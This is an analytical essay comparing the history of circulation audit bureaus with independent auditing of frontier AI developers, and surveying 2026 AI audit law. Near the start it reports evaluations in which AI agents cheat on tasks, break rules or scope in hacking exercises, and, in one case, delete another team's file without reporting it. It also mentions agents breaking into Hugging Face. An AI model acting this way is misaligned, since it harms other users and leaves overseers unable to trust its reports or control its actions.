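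One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a gap far too wide to be luck. But GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%, and if Gray Swan had made 250 runs of each OpenAI model, the difference between Astra and Sol would be less than one run.

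Gray Swan has commercial interests. On 2 December it added results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it seems to be scoring a product that carries its name. The same update added a credit to Meta on the cheating test. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but readers should know about both connections when they compare the scores, just as Rowell's readers needed to know who had bought advertising in the directory.

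A developer's score on Gray Swan's tracker is not comparable with a rival's result from the UK AI Security Institute, much as total circulation is not comparable with paid circulation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and all five cheated. The institute counted actions that broke the rules or went outside the scope of an exercise, and it treated its rates as minimums because its automated monitor could miss cases. Gray Swan used different tasks and also counted methods that technically reached a goal while defeating its purpose.

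### Rules an AI auditor could copy

Several of AAM's rules would need hardly any rewriting, while others would be dangerous without changes.

| AAM's rule | Version for AI |
|---|---|
| Quote the report exactly, name its period and leave the same impression | The same, with the model version added |
| Compare like categories and periods | Compare results from the same test, settings and number of attempts |
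| Mark unaudited figures "subject to audit" | The same, but only if the developer has agreed to an audit by a stated date |
| Send a proof ten days before release | Allow less time if people are in danger, and withhold details of an attack for longer if necessary |
| Hold back the report during some appeals | Publish on time, with the developer's objection attached |
| Send recall notices to members and directories | Also tell the public and anyone known to rely on the report |

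The 3% and 5% thresholds would not work for safeguards. A developer might claim to block 99.9% of harmful requests when the true figure is 99%. By AAM's method, the adjustment is only 0.9%, too small to have any consequences. But the safeguards let through ten harmful requests in every thousand, ten times as many as the developer claimed.

An auditor should compare the failure rate it finds with the rate the developer claimed. It could repeat its explanation in later reports if the observed rate were at least 1.5 times the claimed rate, and refer the case to its board if the observed rate were more than double. It would also have to rule out chance. A developer with a true failure rate of 0.1% would expect ten failures in 10,000 independent requests, but could easily have anywhere from 4 to 17. If the developer had claimed a rate of 0.1%, fifteen failures would be weak evidence against the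 claim, while a hundred would refute it.

If a developer says it ran a test it didn't run, or submits a different model from the one its customers use, the auditor should refer the case to its board the first time it happens, because the size of such a false statement can't be measured.

AAM's notices last for two statements, or about a year. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so a warning should last for a fixed period and appear on the system card of every model the developer releases during that period. The auditor should also count consecutive failures for each company, not each model, because a developer could otherwise clear its record by replacing the model.

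## Getting companies to take part and keeping them in

AAM can censure only publishers that have joined, and joining has always been voluntary. Most publishers joined because advertisers came to treat a missing audit as a sign that something was wrong. That pressure weakened as print advertising shrank, and some publishers left. An AI auditor that relies on developers to take part voluntarily would need similar pressure on them, and so far there is little.

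### How a missing audit became a bad sign

Suppose four magazines distribute 400,000, 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000 copies, and all four claim 400,000. Advertisers know the claims are unreliable but can't tell which magazines distribute more, so they assume that each distributes the average, 250,000. Before an audit bureau opens, each magazine earns $5,000 for a page of advertising, at $20 per thousand copies.

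1. The largest magazine joins. It can now prove its 400,000 copies and charge $8,000, a gain of $3,000 a page.
2. Advertisers work out that the other three average only 200,000 copies, and offer them $4,000. The magazine with 300,000 copies joins and earns $6,000.
3. The remaining two average 150,000, so advertisers offer $3,000. The magazine with 200,000 joins and earns $4,000.
4. Only the smallest is left. Advertisers now know what its refusal means and pay it $2,000, exactly what it would earn with an audit.

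Economists call this process unraveling. It doesn't require honest publishers, only publishers who each earn more by joining.

This works only if enough advertisers distrust unaudited figures. Suppose the two largest magazines have joined, but half of advertisers still believe any figure they read. The magazine with 200,000 copies can charge the trusting half $8,000 and the suspicious half $3,000, an average of $5,500. With an audit it could charge only $4,000, so it stays out.

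Buyers also need somewhere else to spend their money. A shop in a town with one daily newspaper may have to advertise in it whether or not its circulation is audited.

Finally, the audit has to be affordable. If it cost the equivalent of $1,500 a page, the two largest magazines would still join, but the third would not, because it would gain only $1,000. The Alliance for Audited Media makes some allowance for this in its fees. It says that newspapers small enough to qualify for an audit every other year pay half the usual annual fee, and some weeklies that join a group plan pay a quarter.

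Participation in the British circulation bureau took decades to build. In 1931 the Daily Express became the first publisher to join, and another 159 newspapers and magazines followed over the next ten years, according to ABC UK. By 1955 just over 500 publications were reporting audited figures, about a quarter of the total in 1971.

### The Telegraph leaves

On 16 January 2020 the publisher of the Daily Telegraph and Sunday Telegraph announced that it was leaving ABC UK. The daily's average circulation in December had been 317,817, about 12% lower than a year earlier (Tobitt, 2020, *Telegraph pulls out of ABC circulation audit to focus on subscriber-first strategy*). The company said circulation was no longer a "key metric". It now cared most about subscribers, and would publish their number itself and have the accounting firm PwC check it.

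The Telegraph had a reasonable case for leaving the audit. Its digital subscribers had just overtaken its print subscribers, by 213,868 to 209,443, and its digital subscriptions had grown by 44% in 2019, according to the company statement carried by InPublishing. Buyers' suspicion puts pressure on a seller to disclose only if the seller needs their money, so a newspaper that relies increasingly on revenue from readers has less to fear from suspicious advertisers.

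The agencies' trade body, the IPA, still objected that a separate audit, which might not be public, "does not give them the same confidence needed to support advertising expenditure", quoted in The Media Leader's *Alarm bells ring as Daily Telegraph pulls out of ABC audits*. PwC could confirm that the Telegraph had counted its subscribers correctly, but no other newspaper had agreed to use the same counting method. ABC UK offered to develop a common standard for subscriptions. The Telegraph was also up for sale at the time, so its owners had a particular reason to prefer a growing number to a shrinking one.

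A publisher that chooses its own measure can also stop reporting it. The Telegraph last published audited quarterly subscriber figures in January 2024, and its latest subscriber figures of any kind date from December 2024, according to *Most national newspaper sales figures now secret as Reach takes auditing private* (Tobitt, 2026).

### Private figures for national newspapers

Four months after the Telegraph's announcement, ABC UK stopped issuing its monthly report on national newspapers and let each publisher choose whether to make its figures public. A publisher that kept its figures private still had to undergo the same audit, but only agencies that signed a confidentiality agreement would see the result.

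ABC UK said the change would address publishers' concern that the monthly figures were a "stimulus to write a negative narrative of circulation decline" (Mayhew, 2020, *End of the ABCs?*). Publishers felt that a story about falling print sales appeared every month whatever else they had achieved. Advertisers agreed to the change. The head of their trade association, ISBA, "fully supported" it because it would make people less likely to judge a newspaper by print circulation alone (BBC News, *ABC figures*).

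Critics thought publishers were hiding bad news. The Irish media site ilevel wrote that the new standard "hands the keys of the henhouse over to the foxes". Jim Waterson, then the Guardian's media editor, called it "a genius move" and noted that the Sun had been about to lose its place as Britain's best-selling newspaper to the Daily Mail. The Sun's publisher, News UK, was the first to keep its circulation figures private.

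Both sides described the change accurately, but they had different users of the figures in mind. An agency that buys space in the Sun can still see an audited figure, so it is about as well protected from exaggeration as before. Everyone else lost free access to the figures. The Media Reform Coalition, which studies who owns the British press, had to estimate circulation for the newspapers whose figures were no longer public in *Who Owns the Media?* (2021).

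More publishers then opted out. The Guardian and Observer made their circulation figures private in September 2021, and in February 2026 so did Reach, whose nine national titles include the Mirror and the Express. By the end of that month every national newspaper had done the same, according to ABC UK's *National Newspaper Data*. This looks like unraveling in reverse. A missing figure drew attention when nearly every newspaper published its circulation, but once several large publishers had withheld theirs, people could infer little from another refusal, and any newspaper that kept publishing would face the stories about decline alone.

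ABC UK did keep its members. The Telegraph titles are back on its list of audited newspapers, reporting privately like the others. ABC UK may well have had to choose between private audits and no audits, since the large regional publisher Newsquest had withdrawn all its titles the year before. But ABC UK first made this concession to one troubled sector and has since offered it to other publications that report monthly, according to its *All UK national newspapers move to private circulation reporting*.

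An AI auditor might face the same choice, and should be much more reluctant to accept private reports. Advertisers could agree to confidentiality because they were nearly the only people who lost money from a false circulation figure. If an AI developer's business customers agreed to confidentiality, they would see the report on its safeguards, but the people whom a failed safeguard would hurt would not.

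### Closures and a merger

Malaysia's circulation audit bureau, founded in 1975, got most of its money from newspapers' membership fees. In September 2019 three of the country's largest newspapers, The Star, Sin Chew Daily and China Press, said they would withdraw. The bureau closed by the end of the year, leaving the country with no independent check on print circulation.

The British bureau once audited more than 100 titles in the Irish Republic, but only five paid newspapers remained by early 2020, according to ilevel's *Irish Newspaper Circulation July-Dec 2019* (2020). In the United States, Verified Audit Circulation had more than 1,250 client publications in 2008. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and liquidated its assets.

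A bureau can collapse faster than its industry because many of its costs are fixed. If it needs $2 million a year and has 100 equal members, each pays $20,000. If 20 leave, the other 80 must pay $25,000 each, and some of them will decide the audit is no longer worth the price. If another 20 leave, the fee rises to about $33,000. AAM's board can adjust fees when income doesn't match costs. It can also cut spending, but members have less reason to stay if the auditors do less work.

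The 2023 merger of AAM and BPA Worldwide probably slowed this spiral in North America by spreading the cost of staff and software over more publications. But it left buyers and publishers with fewer alternatives if AAM's work deteriorates.

Advertisers had also changed how they bought ads. Netimperative, a digital marketing site, pointed out that automated buying let brands target particular kinds of readers across many publications, so any single publisher mattered less to them. Advertisers who buy this way don't choose the newspaper, so they have little use for its circulation figures.

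### The audit that a departing publisher owes

A publisher that expects a bad audit has a reason to resign before the auditor arrives. For example, a newspaper might have released two statements since its last audit, each claiming 100,000 copies, while knowing that the true figure is 80,000. If it could resign immediately, nobody would check the false figures and it would keep the money it had earned from them.

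AAM therefore accepts a publisher's resignation only after the publisher has paid its outstanding fees and AAM has audited every statement released since the last audit. When AAM processes the resignation, it also removes any unaudited filings from its database. An advertiser, which has made no claims about circulation, only has to give notice.

The rule is weaker than it looks, because a publisher that wants to leave has little reason to fear losing its membership. If it refuses the final audit, AAM's staff tell the board what they intend to do, which may be to terminate the membership. The board could also expel the publisher for refusing access to its records and tell members why, so the advertisers in AAM would at least know that it had not left on good terms.

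AI evaluators could strengthen such a rule. When a developer joins, it could deposit the cost of a final audit, so the auditor doesn't have to ask a hostile former member for money. It could also agree to keep the relevant logs and model versions for a fixed period after leaving. The auditor should announce every withdrawal the same day and list the claims it hasn't yet checked.

### New work for the auditors

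The bureaus that survived found other things to audit. ABC UK issued its first certificates for website traffic in 1997 and now also checks companies' defenses against advertising fraud, their handling of personal data, and the advertising that retailers sell on their own sites.

AAM has moved in the same direction. According to its blog, it certifies digital billboards, trade events, advertising in doctors' offices, retailers' measurement of ads, and companies' environmental and privacy practices. It also offers media companies an "Ethical AI" certification, first earned by Integral Ad Science (IAS), one of the verification firms that Adalytics had criticized. IAS may have deserved the certificate, since how responsibly a company uses AI is separate from how well it detects bots, but an advertiser could easily confuse the two.

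New income makes it harder for a client to pressure an auditor. If one newspaper chain supplies 15% of a bureau's revenue, the bureau will hesitate to censure it. If certifications double the bureau's revenue, the chain's share falls to 7.5%. The bureau can also keep experienced auditors whom it couldn't afford on print fees alone.

But diversification didn't save every auditor. The Malaysian bureau had taken on the job of verifying web audience figures, and Verified Audit Circulation had sold website audits for years before it failed. New services can also make an auditor more dependent on each client, because a company that buys an audit, a privacy certificate and an AI certificate from the same body can take all three elsewhere after one bad result. And judging whether a company uses AI ethically takes different skills from counting copies. A bureau's reputation for counting helps to sell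 an AI certificate, but it isn't evidence that the bureau can assess AI use well.

AI evaluators will get similar offers, such as advising a developer on its safety policy or training its staff. An evaluator that accepts such work shouldn't audit the same developer, and it should publish what share of its income comes from the company that pays it the most.

### Whether the market rewards AI developers for audits

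The reasoning that filled ABC's membership list works only partly for AI.

Cost is the smallest obstacle for the largest companies. Even at the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a basic audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue only 0.12% of that revenue. A small developer might need a reduced fee, like the one AAM charges weeklies.

It is less clear whether buyers notice. An advertiser could look up whether a magazine belonged to ABC, but an AI developer can almost always point to some outside testing. Until evaluators print a level of assurance on every report, a developer can pay for a light audit and get much of the benefit of a thorough one.

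Buyers also want only some of what a safety audit covers. A bank would probably pay more for a model if an auditor had confirmed that it doesn't leak customers' data. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the model won't help a stranger make a weapon. There is little public evidence that customers have left a developer, or that investors have marked one down, because it lacked an outside evaluation of that second kind. Insurers, at least those willing to cover AI, have a stronger interest in such evaluations.

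Developers' actions in 2026 suggest that political pressure, which can fade as quickly as it arises, influenced them more than customers did. OpenAI promised outside evaluators deeper access in September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The six companies that agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year made that pledge to the White House.

Each departure does more damage because there are so few AI developers. ABC UK's list of national newspapers has only 22 titles, nine of them owned by one company, so it resembles the AI industry much more than ABC's thousand members of 1915 do. Soon after one prominent departure from that list, ABC UK made a concession to all the rest. ABC UK has not said that the departure caused the concession, and the pandemic had just cut print sales sharply. Still, an AI auditor with five or six important members should expect the same kind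 of pressure.

Fast releases are another obstacle. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by early December Gray Swan was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model remains a company's best for twelve weeks and an audit takes eight, customers can use the findings for only four. The company could delay the release until the audit is finished, but eight weeks of lost sales would cost it far more than the auditor's fee.

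One solution is to split the work between an annual audit and a much shorter check before each release. The audit could cover things that change slowly, such as how the company decides on a release, who can overrule the safety staff and how it stores its logs, and the check would cover the new model. Developers would have less reason to leave if the check delayed each release by only days, though it would miss more problems.

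### What the law required in December 2026

No law in the jurisdictions below yet requires a developer to have an outside party evaluate its models before release. The table shows how close each jurisdiction comes to requiring this.

| Law or policy | Outside evaluation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required, though developers must evaluate the riskiest models themselves | In force |
| EU code of practice | Promised by companies that sign, with exceptions | In force |
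| California's SB 53 | Disclosed only | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosed only | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Audit of the company's compliance mandatory, outside tests of models disclosed only | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| British policy | Voluntary | No bill yet |

The European Union requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to document the results. The AI Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer may do the evaluation and documentation itself, but the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

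The code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta said in 2025 it would, and show compliance another way.

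**California and New York** rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report for each new model to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by stating that none did. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on companies with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In November, New York announced that a state research center would test models to check what companies say, according to Shanklin's *New York Will Independently Test AI Models*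 (2026).

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's main safety section. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

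NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But the same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who checked for such statements would have to compare the developer's public claims with its internal evidence, much as ABC did with a publisher's statement.

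The law's greater weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The ban on payment by results doesn't change that.

Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A $1 million fine is more than a basic audit costs, so refusing to hire an auditor would make no financial sense. But it is too small to deter a company with billions in revenue from hiding something serious. Losing access to the market may be a bigger threat. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

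Congress could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, released in June 2026, that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The bill would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Developers would face more audits than Illinois requires if the bill passed in that form, but no required audits if Congress passed only the suspension.

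Britain has no comparable law. The UK Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November 2026 that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement that includes independent checks on AI. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles settled before a British AI bill. Until then, developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models.

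### Liability as a reason to invite an auditor

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case. The case matters to auditors because a state can sue on behalf of people who never bought anything from the developer, and whose interests therefore have little influence on the AI market.

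A developer that expects such lawsuits has a reason to pay for outside checks. If it faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $500 million, its expected loss is $10 million a year. An audit that cuts the chance to 1.5% lowers that expected loss by $2.5 million a year and may cost $1 million. The audit report could also help the developer show in court that it took reasonable care.

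The same report can hurt the developer, though. If an auditor warns that a safeguard is weak and the company does nothing, a plaintiff can use the report after an accident to show that the company knew. A cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning the audit, or try to keep its findings vague. Liability therefore encourages audits most at companies that intend to act on the findings.

If audits are mandatory, a developer can't avoid outside checks by not asking for them. Mandatory audits also change what a court might expect of a developer, which would struggle to argue that outside checks are impractical once all its competitors have them.

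### Membership backed by a legal duty

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency rules require less government work than audits, and they give evaluators public claims to test. But the 1912 law on sworn circulation figures also mandated transparency, and advertisers still went on to found ABC.

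The strongest argument for a mandate is that it reaches companies that would never volunteer. A careful developer gains little from an audit if its customers don't care, and may lose time to a competitor that skips it. A mandate requires both to be audited. That may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reported their support, along with trade groups' worries about liability, unclear standards and the effect on developers who release their models openly.

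Mandates can fail too, because a company that must have an audit but doesn't want one will look for the cheapest auditor that satisfies the law. Members of a voluntary body at least want buyers to believe the result. They may also share information that no law requires, as the developers in METR's pilot did when they gave access to their internal models. A voluntary body can also change its tests in a month, while a legislature might need two years.

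The two methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. The law could require every large developer to undergo regular audits, including a final one before it stops offering its models. An independent body, funded by a compulsory levy, could choose the auditors and keep the tests up to date. A developer could then dispute the body's methods, but it couldn't withdraw from the audits over the disagreement.

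Illinois has not set up such a body. Its law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. The first mandatory audits are about a year away. If evaluators, insurers and governments haven't agreed on a standard by then, the first few audit firms, chosen by the developers, will probably set it by default.
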